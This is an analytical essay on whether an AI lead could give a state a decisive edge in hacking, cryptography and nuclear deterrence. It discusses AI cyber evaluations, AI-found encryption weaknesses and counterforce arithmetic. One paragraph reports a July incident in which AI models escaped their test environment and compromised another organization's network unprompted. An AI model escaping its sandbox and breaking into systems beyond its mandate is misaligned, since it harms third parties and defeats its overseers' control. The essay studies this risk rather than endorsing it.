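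In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI did not know whether these results were a new trend or a single jump. With a doubling time of eight months, a six-month lead means 1.7 times the hacking ability; with 4.7 months, it means 2.4 times.

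OpenAI has reached a similar level. In September it announced that its Astra model had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and it initially limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

AISI's simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders, they lacked common defensive tools, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

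AI models have also broken into at least one real network. Senator Warner's office (2026) describes a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised another organization's network without being told to. Insurance Journal reports, apparently about the same incident, that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One case is weak evidence of how often such models would succeed against a power grid or a defence ministry.

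### The claim about classified systems

On 11 June 2026 US Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, no government agency has publicly confirmed the claim, and nobody has disclosed which systems were involved.

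TechRadar, relying on the Associated Press, reports that Warner made the remark at a congressional hearing and that the break-in was part of a controlled exercise. Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* objects to social media posts that presented the remark as an NSA announcement. It points out that Warner was relaying a private conversation and that the word "test", which appeared in early viral posts, is not in the quotation. According to the blog, the most credible reading is an authorised exercise on replicas of the networks. That is plausible, but the quotation does not mention replicas either.

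Even if Rudd was correctly quoted, the claim's significance depends on where the model started and whether anyone was defending the networks. Classified networks are usually separate from the public internet, so a foreign attacker would first have to find a way in, whereas an authorised tester can be given a connection. The claim would fit AISI's results quite well if the model started inside and met no resistance, but a model that started outside and got past alert defenders would be far more capable than AISI could establish. Warner's remark gives governments a good reason to check their networks, but it is weak evidence that a rival could take control of them.

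### From a break-in to lasting damage

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) distinguishes several meanings of the balance, including how difficult an attack is and how much damage it does. AI could make break-ins much easier without making each one much more harmful. When hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, the utilities restored it within about six hours, partly by sending staff to operate switches by hand.

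To gain a decisive advantage over a great power, an attacker would have to disable many systems at once and keep them disabled. AISI's results give a rough idea of how hard it would be to disable them at once. Suppose an attacker has to compromise five separate networks, each as difficult as The Last Ones. The newer Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 60% of attempts, so the chance of compromising all five at the first attempt is about 8%. With three attempts at each, it rises to 72%. If the networks are as difficult as Cooling Tower, the chance is 0.2% with one attempt at each and 12% with three.

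Real attackers may not get three attempts, because a failed one can alert the defenders. A state could still prepare by breaking into networks months ahead and waiting, as long as nobody found the intrusion or happened to repair the flaw. This would shorten the final operation but add to its conversion time, since the attacker would have to keep checking that its access still worked.

After an attack, defenders can study how it worked and repair the same flaw in other systems, so a second wave would need new flaws. An attacker who wants to keep a power grid down has to cause physical damage or keep breaking in faster than the operators can recover.

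The best argument that AI could change this is about scale. Attacking one utility used to take a team of specialists, and few states have many such teams. A state with enough chips could run thousands of agents against hundreds of utilities at once, and there would be too few repair crews to respond to every attack. Nobody has shown that AI can do this against active defenders. Even if it could, the victim would still have its armed forces, including its nuclear weapons unless the attack also reached the systems that command them.

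The evidence is much stronger for a temporary advantage over poorly defended organizations than for one over a great power. Criminals or a hostile state could badly harm hospitals and small water companies during this period, but that would not stop the victims' government from retaliating.

### Weaknesses in encryption

A mathematical weakness in encryption could give an attacker a longer advantage, because it would affect every system that relies on the same mathematics. Internet traffic depends on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if they have never communicated before. It also provides digital signatures, which let a computer check that an update comes from the software's maker. Most systems have used methods called RSA and elliptic curves. Governments and companies are now replacing these with post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand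 attacks by future quantum computers.

AI's ability in this field became public in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. They had also found a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected systems in use. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the model completed the HAWK research in about 60 hours.

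In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that some such results are easier to check than others. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. A modest speed-up like the AES result is harder to verify, and even a computer-checked proof needs experts to confirm that it proves the right statement. A state that used AI to find a weakness might therefore need time to confirm it.

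On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new post-quantum standards. The attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to accelerate their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Those discoveries were separate from the attack Anthropic had published, though many people assumed they were the same.

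The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that a separate discovery existed and was new and valid. He said Britain had learned of it from the United States through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He saw no immediate threat and expected any use of it to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals.

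On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The two companies had separately found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models and reported them to the American government. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

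It is still unclear how serious the weaknesses are. Neither the companies nor the government have explained whether the findings break the affected methods or only undermine some of their assumptions (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*). From the wording of the NSA's advice, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda guessed that common 256-bit elliptic curves were broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA might still serve as a stopgap. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects this and other reactions.

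*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. In the terms of the threshold model, they have found a promising capability but have not yet turned it into a working attack. VandeHei also reports that private talks with the government began in the summer. Most owners of vulnerable systems heard nothing until December, so they lost months when they could have started preparing.

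### Why migration decides how long the window lasts

A software company can repair an ordinary flaw with one update. Replacing a cryptographic method requires an organization to find every place that uses it, change each one, and make sure the systems at the other end of every connection can use the new method. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA's advice begins with an inventory and includes a plan for equipment that cannot be updated.

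| Organization | Target for finishing | Time left in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Up to 7 months |
| Google | 2029 | 2 to 3 years |
| American federal government | 2030 (previously 2035) | 3 to 4 years |
| Highest-priority British systems | End of 2030 | 4 years |

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years from now, so large organizations can evidently move much faster when they are worried enough. But both are young, well-funded companies with few machines that are decades old. From 1 January 2027, new US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods, but the rule does not cover equipment already installed.

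Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that ordinary users will get the rest through automatic updates. The remaining 30% probably includes much of the equipment that is hardest to change. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), considers it fortunate that AI has become good at finding weaknesses just as the world is choosing new encryption methods, because AI can expose bad ones before everyone depends on them.

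A lead in AI matters less here than in ordinary hacking. Suppose the leader finishes migrating to new encryption in mid-2027 and has a working attack on the old encryption by January 2028. The follower builds the same attack six months later but does not finish migrating until the end of 2030. The leader can read the follower's current messages for three years, while the follower's attack is useless against the leader's new encryption. Even if the follower matches the leader's AI, this window stays open until the follower finishes migrating. Finishing two years earlier would shorten it from three years to one.

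This also means a leader who migrates first gains more from the same discovery. A rival might see a hurried American migration as preparation for using an attack, even if the only aim was protection. Publishing the warning reduces that danger by giving the rival a reason to migrate too.

Migration cannot protect messages that an enemy has already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in order to read it once they can. A recorded message is at risk if

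migration time + time the message must stay secret > time until the attack works

Suppose migration takes four years, the attack becomes possible in five, and messages must stay secret for ten. The organization finishes migrating a year before the attack becomes possible, but once it does, an enemy who recorded the organization's traffic can read everything sent during those four years. Messages sent today would be exposed five years too early, and those sent just before the switch nine years too early.

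Attackers can use recorded traffic only to read old messages. These might reveal spies, weapon designs or war plans, some of which would still matter years later. That could help a state prepare for a war, but it would not by itself disarm its rival. Forged digital signatures could do more immediate harm, for example by making a malicious update look genuine. But forgery works only while systems still accept the old signature method, so migrating to a new one ends that danger.

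The replacement standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, may also have weaknesses. Otto reports that after working on them, Anthropic described itself as "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. The NSA still recommends the new standards, and the known attack on them is far from practical. But if AI keeps finding weaknesses, organizations may have to change methods more than once. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* advises them to plan for cryptography that changes faster than they are used to. If algorithms were easy to replace, the next window would be much shorter.

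### The request to pause research

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (summarized in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed this at the time. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the research and use it to break encryption.

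*Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) cites a Reuters source who said that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October and that Google had largely stopped such work in November. Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for researchers and a rule requiring companies to submit significant findings to the agency first.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure when defenders need time to react. But she argues that cryptography has become trustworthy through decades of attempts to break it, and that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells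 encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI, which also have an interest in continuing the research, cite Goldwasser's argument in their joint statement.

Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports Goldwasser's view because it suggests that others could find them too. This is limited evidence about China, because both companies are American and used models more advanced than any they had released. AISI estimated in July that Chinese models were four to seven months behind in hacking, but nobody has published a comparable figure for cryptography.

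Theft could remove even that delay, which gives the NSA a reasonable case for restricting the development of finished attacks. Defenders need to know which methods are weak, but they can replace them without a finished attack. If the companies stopped before building one, there would be less to steal. Halting all searches for weaknesses would be riskier, because defenders would not learn what else to replace. If a Chinese laboratory is six months away from the same discovery, a year's pause in the United States will not protect a system that migrates in 2030.

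## Could AI briefly expose a rival's nuclear forces?

Shutting down a rival's power grid would leave its nuclear weapons in place, so an attacker that wanted a decisive advantage would also have to disarm the rival. AI could make some nuclear weapons much easier to find, perhaps suddenly. But an attacker has to find nearly all of them, and AI seems to help least with those on submarines, which are the hardest to find. A large nuclear power is therefore more likely to doubt its deterrent for a time than to lose it. Some states with small arsenals face a greater risk of losing theirs.

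### What a disarming strike must achieve

In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, considered three ways to prevent retaliation: destroying the rival's weapons, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, and shooting down whatever the rival launches.

Missile silos don't move, so the attacker knows where they are, but it has to hit them almost directly and before their missiles launch. A land-based missile takes a little under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and many nuclear states plan to launch on warning, which means firing back while the attacker's warheads are still in the air. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) points out that a submarine near the coast could fire a missile on a low path that covers 2,000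 kilometres in ten minutes. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that leaders would need more than 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a response.

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. In peacetime most of these launchers stay in garrisons, where they are as easy to hit as silos, but in a crisis they would drive out and hide. Pimpale therefore thinks the most feasible attack is a surprise attack in peacetime, when the only hidden weapons are on a handful of submarines at sea. But even one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

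### Why 95% is not enough

Suppose a rival has n launchers and the attacker destroys each one independently with probability p. Then

average number of survivors = n × (1 − p)

chance that none survives = pⁿ

| Chance of destroying each launcher | 100 launchers: average survivors | 100 launchers: chance that none survives | 20 launchers: average survivors | 20 launchers: chance that none survives |
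|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.02 | 98% |

An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would leave five on average and would almost never destroy them all. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 100, it would need about a 99.9% chance against each.

Missile defense relaxes this requirement. If a strike has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, and the attacker can intercept 80% of the warheads launched, then a launcher carrying a single warhead has only a 1% chance of surviving and getting it through. The chance that nothing gets through rises from 0.6% without missile defense to 37% with it.

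A shared failure can change the result much more. Suppose all 100 launchers receive their orders through the same communication links, and the attacker has a 60% chance of cutting those links for as long as it needs to destroy the launchers. If the links go down, no launcher fires. If they hold, the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation is again 0.6%. Its overall chance is then about 60%, and doubling the number of launchers would barely reduce it if the new ones relied on the same links.

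Shared failures can also hurt the attacker. Suppose it uses the same image-recognition software to find every launcher, and there is a 10% chance that the rival has a decoy that fools the software. An attacker that believed it was 99.9% effective against each launcher would have an 81% chance of total success rather than the 90% it expected. If the decoy worked, the attacker could miss dozens of launchers at once.

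### The case that forces are becoming easier to destroy

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that technology was eroding the two main ways of protecting nuclear weapons, hardening and concealment. They summarize the argument in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. Better guidance raised the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo from about 9% in 1985 to about 90% by 2017.

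If each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its silo and warheads fail independently, firing one at each of 200 silos would leave 20 intact on average. Firing two at each would leave two, and three would leave 0.2. At 9%, an attacker would have needed 49 warheads to be 99% sure of destroying a single silo, and couldn't have used them in quick succession because the explosion from a near miss can destroy or deflect the next warhead. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, a review of Lieber and Press's work, explains that accuracy also removes this problem, since accurate warheads either hit or fail to arrive.

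Accuracy also allows an attacker to use smaller warheads that explode high enough to avoid fallout. Pimpale estimates that a disarming strike could then kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which would make leaders more willing to consider one.

Mobile launchers depend on concealment. In the Gulf War, the coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, but satellites and intercepts still produce more data than human analysts can examine. AI could help analyse it. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training software to recognise them.

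Finding a launcher sooner also makes it easier to hit. If it can drive in any direction, then

area to attack = π × (speed × time since the last sighting)²

A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometres if it was last seen half an hour before the warheads arrive. Cutting the time between sighting and arrival to ten minutes reduces the area to 140 square kilometres, so the attacker needs far fewer warheads. But that time includes the warheads' flight, which better image analysis does not shorten. A rival could also quadruple the area by driving its launchers twice as fast.

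In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, the Chinese scholar Li Bin argued that the survival of China's DF-31 mobile missile is not guaranteed, because the American arsenal is so large. He also argued that fairly simple countermeasures might prevent a proposed system of radar satellites from tracking the missile continuously. Li thought that neither country could be completely confident of an advantage.

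Pimpale's newer argument is that AI could make dense satellite networks and huge missile defenses affordable. An attacker could already build them in principle, but they cost too much. If an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, one side can add missiles for much less than the other spends to stop them. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. If the leader alone had such AI, its interceptors could become cheaper than the follower's missiles.

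The accounts Pimpale cites don't quite support a tenfold fall. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, 31 to 51% of spending goes to producing what they sell, and the rest to research and administration. If AI made all the research and administration free, costs would fall only two- or threefold, and the $10 million interceptor would still cost at least $3 million. A tenfold fall would also require production costs to drop by roughly 70 to 80%. Pimpale replies that components would become cheaper too, since a satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand. Specialised electronics may become that much cheaper, but a similar fall for a whole missile seems unlikely.

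### Submarines are still hard to find

Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, which are very quiet. Winter-Levy mentions that nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other. An optimist about AI would hope to find them by combining sonar with magnetic sensors, satellite images of faint wakes and fleets of underwater drones. Pimpale also suggests satellites with lasers, which can detect submarines down to about 200 metres in some conditions, but accepts that only drones could follow one continuously.

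*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and concluded that a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades is "highly unlikely". The only real improvement came from using AI to process passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, and Sanchez calls that improvement evolutionary.

In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) expects American, Russian and Chinese submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because the technology that could help find them also helps protect them. Russia and China keep their missile submarines near home, in waters they defend with aircraft, ships and mines. New sensors are easier to install and maintain there than in a distant ocean, so the defender will probably have them working first. Detection software that reacts to fainter signals will also raise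 more false alarms, and more computing can't remove that trade-off.

The threat looks much greater in a Chinese study from August 2025, which suggested that AI-driven hunting could reduce a submarine's chance of survival to 5%, as Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. But the study was about naval combat, where the hunters may already know roughly where to look. Even if the figure applied to missile submarines and each one's survival were independent of the others', there would still be a 40% chance that at least one in a fleet of ten survived.

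Cold War history supports Lieber and Press's argument, since for parts of that period the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. But Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, whereas American submarines are much quieter and have direct access to two oceans. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for extending their argument to the American fleet. The objection is weaker for Chinese and Russian submarines, which Stefanick considers easier to detect.

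### Stopping the launch order or the missile

An attacker could hack the command system instead of finding every weapon. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and the hardest to assess from outside. The American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some states have command bunkers 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit.

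In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon points out that cutting a state's communications disarms it only temporarily. The attacker still has to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links come back. Some states have also prepared for losing contact. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built the Dead Hand system, which was meant to trigger retaliation automatically. So in the example above, an attacker with a 60% chance of cutting the links might have a much lower chance of escaping retaliation.

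Missile defense is far from ready to stop the surviving weapons. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Firing four at every incoming warhead would stop about 96% of them, but the supply would run out after 11 warheads. Pimpale imagines a network of about 100,000 interceptors in space. Winter-Levy says the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

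An attacker must also consider weapons that don't arrive by missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. He argues that these might get through, since drug smugglers do despite great efforts to stop them.

### No rehearsal

Fearon mainly argues that nobody could reliably estimate a disarming strike's chance of success. Such a strike needs thousands of uncertain steps to work together, the first time, against an enemy trying to disrupt them. Better AI might produce better simulations, but the attacker couldn't tell whether they were better, because there are no real disarming strikes to compare them with.

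To be 95% confident that a method fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker would need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure, but it cannot run even one full trial. Winter-Levy notes that it also cannot test malware on a rival's actual command system, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of an attack.

The attacker can test some steps, however. It can fire missiles at dummy silos and track real launchers every day in peacetime, as the American navy did with Soviet submarines. But it can't learn this way how many launchers it has missed, or which decoys and jammers the rival is saving for a war. Lalwani asks whether a president who heard that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons would believe it. A president would have good reason to doubt the claim, even if it were true.

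Fearon's other argument is that countermeasures are cheap. States can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, or choose routes by tossing a coin, which no AI can predict. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI could even help the side that is hiding, by improving deception and so acting as a "fog of war machine". Geist also thinks that combining all the necessary sensor data may be impossible for any computer. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far, but the case against a reliable first strike doesn't depend on that claim.

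### Could detection improve faster than a rival can hide?

Fearon and Geist mostly ask whether a rival can restore its deterrent. For a temporary window, how long the rival takes to do so also matters. Winter-Levy thinks threatened states could adapt too late, either because AI is improving very quickly or because their governments are slow to react.

Forecasts for China show how long it takes to build more weapons. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected China to double its deliverable warheads from about 350 to 700 within a few years, and the Pentagon projected at least 1,500 by 2035. The table compares this with how long other measures take. Nobody has measured most of these times, so those without a source are rough guesses.

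| Measure | Side it helps | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Better analysis of data already collected | Attacker | Months |
| New satellites, underwater drones and interceptors | Attacker | 2–5 years after gaining a large AI lead (Pimpale) |
| Sending launchers out of garrisons and more submarines to sea | Defender | Days to weeks |
| Netting and simple decoys | Defender | Weeks to months |
| Doubling China's deliverable warheads | Defender | A few years (Lieber and Press) |
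| A new class of submarine | Defender | About a decade |

A rival probably can't keep up just by building more launchers. Suppose an attacker misses 10% of 100 launchers and halves that share every year. To keep ten survivors, the rival would need 200 launchers after one year, 400 after two and 800 after three. Extra warheads on the same launchers wouldn't help, because the attacker would have no more targets to hit.

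Hiding the launchers is quicker. If the rival adds 700 convincing decoys to its 100 launchers, an attacker with 400 warheads to spare can hit only half of the 800 targets, and about 50 real launchers survive. The attacker may then learn to recognise the decoys, which would force the rival to improve them. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) calls this coevolution, because each side adapts to the other. Pimpale expects a leader with much better AI to go through these rounds faster than its rival. This is plausible for software but less so for anything that either side has to build.

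The rival also has to know that it needs to hide. It would see new satellites and could respond while the leader was still launching them. But Winter-Levy warns that the rival might not notice if the leader got much better at analysing data it already had. A window is most likely to open this way. Suppose the rival needs five months to suspect that its launchers are exposed and one more to hide them, while the leader needs four months to confirm what it has found. If the rival's AI takes at least six months to catch up, the leader has a usable window of two months against the launchers.

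During those two months, though, the leader also needs a way to counter the rival's submarines. A breakthrough against launchers in 2028 and another against submarines in 2036 would not allow a disarming strike if the rival had hidden its launchers in between. The two advantages have to overlap, and the evidence on submarines suggests that they won't soon.

If the follower's AI caught up, the follower could examine its own forces as the leader does and find out which ones it needed to move or disguise. Catching up would not by itself hide its launchers.

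The Soviet case shows that a period of exposure can be long. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, cited by Winter-Levy, found that the Soviet Union was somewhat slow to make its submarines quieter and change how it used them. The United States had an advantage in tracking them at times between the 1960s and the 1980s. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 concluded that, on generous assumptions, a new type of missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Winter-Levy still thinks the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

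### Weakening a deterrent without removing it

A rival may become alarmed long before an attacker could disarm it. Suppose a government used to expect 80 of its 100 launchers to survive an attack and now expects only 20. The attacker still has almost no chance of destroying all 100, but the government now expects to have only a quarter as many launchers left to retaliate with, and it doesn't know whether the trend will continue.

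Experts disagree about how much such a loss matters. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think an attacker that destroyed 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would gain very little, because the remaining 10% would devastate it. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defense research institute NIDS, describes optimists who think even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. American governments, however, have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, a view known as damage limitation. An attacker that accepts this view might find a partial first strike useful, or at least threaten one more credibly.

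Both views can be right about different decisions. A government choosing calmly between peace and a surprise attack would hardly accept losing two cities, but if it believed nuclear war was about to start anyway, it might well prefer losing two to losing 20. Fearon therefore thinks a premeditated strike is unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

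The measures that protect a weakened deterrent can be dangerous too. Mobile launchers have more accidents when they drive faster. A government that fears losing its communications may let lower-ranking officers decide to launch. If it fears losing its silos, it may rely more on launch on warning, which is dangerous because early-warning systems have given several false alarms. A temporary improvement in detection could therefore raise the risk of nuclear war even if the AI leader never intended to use it.

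### States with small arsenals

To have a 90% chance of destroying all of a rival's launchers, an attacker needs to be 99.9% effective against each one if there are 100, but only 99.5% effective if there are 20. Against the smaller force, it can also aim more warheads at each target, and its missile defenses have fewer surviving missiles to stop. Lieber and Press expect the strongest nuclear powers to be able to protect their forces and weaker ones to struggle.

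North Korea is the clearest example. Lieber and Press mapped how well sensors could cover its roads and concluded that its mobile missiles were vulnerable. Ludvik notes that Lieber and Press acknowledge the result does not carry over directly to countries as large as Russia or China. A modest improvement in AI could therefore expose North Korea's launchers while making little difference to China's.

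Where a state keeps its nuclear weapons can matter more than how many it has. Britain keeps all of its weapons on submarines. If only one submarine is on patrol, an attacker with a 95% chance of finding and sinking it has a 95% chance of destroying the whole force, provided that the attacker also destroys the submarines in port. But if Sanchez is right about detection, the chance is far lower, and Britain's force is safer than a larger one on North Korea's roads.

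Small arsenals have been vulnerable before. Ludvik points out that stronger states have considered disarming attacks on small nuclear powers during crises but have not carried them out. Conventional deterrence was one of the main reasons, along with alliances, norms and geography. An attacker that found every North Korean nuclear weapon would still face conventional missiles within range of Seoul.

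## Could a state use a lead of months before it closes?

A state with an AI lead of four to seven months could probably use it to steal secrets, and perhaps to sabotage networks it had already broken into. It could not conquer a great power in that time, because too much of the work depends on soldiers, factories and political decisions. What a government can do with a short lead depends mainly on how long it takes to turn a new capability into reliable operations. The United States, for example, had a monopoly on atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but for most of that time it had too few to carry out its own war plans.

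### From a model to an operation

A government first has to notice that it is ahead in something useful, even though it can't test its rival's private models. It then needs access to the best model, which in the United States belongs to a company. Specialists have to test the model on realistic targets, connect it to classified networks and train people to use it. Planners have to prepare the operation and work out how the rival might respond. Political leaders then have to approve it and settle on an aim. A government that could blind a rival's radars for two months would still need to know what it wanted the rival to give up and what would happen once the radars worked again.

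A state can find it hard to get access to an AI company's models. In mid-July 2026 the US Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later it told them they didn't have to do so immediately, though litigation could still change that. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's ban on using its products for domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. *US AI arms race* (2026), a ChinaTechNews summary of reporting by the New York Times, adds that the NSA kept experimental access to Anthropic's Mythos model throughout, and was using it to test American military networks and search for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

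In mid-August the NSA was still testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so testing had apparently taken at least four months, as long as the shortest estimates of America's lead in hacking. This is only a rough guide to how long a state needs to put a lead to use, because the NSA may have started before April and would be unlikely to announce a successful operation. China's government could probably get access faster, since a 2017 law requires Chinese companies to support intelligence work, but it would still have to do the testing.

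### New weapons take years

The US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reviewed 104 of the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes. On average, major programmes now expect to take more than 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, and a six-month lead would cover about 4% of that time.

The Pentagon also has a faster route, which programmes are supposed to complete within five years. But 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology, and GAO found that some finish without producing anything soldiers can use. Software-heavy equipment can be slow too. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the Army's programme for augmented-reality close-combat headgear has yet to produce anything usable.

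These figures exaggerate the delay for some uses of AI. The 12-year average covers new submarines and nuclear missiles, whereas an existing drone may need only a software update. Governments also move faster in wartime. But even the Manhattan Project, with almost unlimited money and high priority, took about three years to produce a bomb.

Cyber operations need far less new hardware, but serious ones have still taken months to prepare. The hackers behind Ukraine's 2015 blackout had been inside the utilities' networks for at least six months. American agencies said in 2024 that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, but the group was probably waiting for an order, so this shows how long attackers can stay hidden. The Ukrainian case is a better guide to how long preparation takes, because the attackers had to learn how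 each utility controlled its equipment. AI could do much of that analysis faster once it was inside.

### What AI could speed up

AI can shorten some parts of the work much more than others. Roughly:

new conversion time = time AI cannot shorten + (time AI can shorten ÷ speed-up)

Suppose a cyber operation normally takes 12 months to prepare. Finding flaws, writing code and drafting plans take nine months, and legal approval, trials on real equipment and the final decision take three. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, preparation takes 3.9 months, so a state with a five-month lead and slower defenders has about one month to act. If AI does it a hundred times as fast, preparation still takes 3.1 months. Cutting the second part from three months to one would save more time than going from a tenfold to a hundredfold speed-up.

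The same tenfold speed-up does much less for a weapon that takes 12 years, half of it in factories and field trials. The weapon would still take 6.6 years.

| Step | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the lead | Analysing tests and intelligence | Learning about the rival's private models |
| Getting access | Very little | Contracts, security clearances and court cases |
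| Testing | Building simulated targets and running trials | Trials on real equipment |
| Integration | Writing and checking software | Replacing old hardware |
| Training | Teaching, and doing some operators' jobs | Joint exercises by military units |
| Planning | Drafting and comparing plans | Moving troops, ships and supplies |
| Decision and aim | Predicting the rival's response | Agreement among leaders, and with allies |

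Some of these steps can overlap. Lawyers can work while engineers test the model, and a government that expects to gain a lead can sign contracts and choose targets before the model exists. Conversion time therefore depends partly on policy. A slightly worse model might be more useful to a prepared government than a better one would be to a government still debating how to use it.

Leaders would also need a reason to trust an AI's plans. To be 95% confident that an AI's operations fail less than 10% of the time, a government would need 29 successful exercises in a row. At one a week that takes nearly seven months, but at four a week it takes just over seven weeks. With enough computing power and realistic test networks, a government could test cyber operations much faster, but it is much harder to run more exercises with ships and soldiers.

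### Would adoption take decades?

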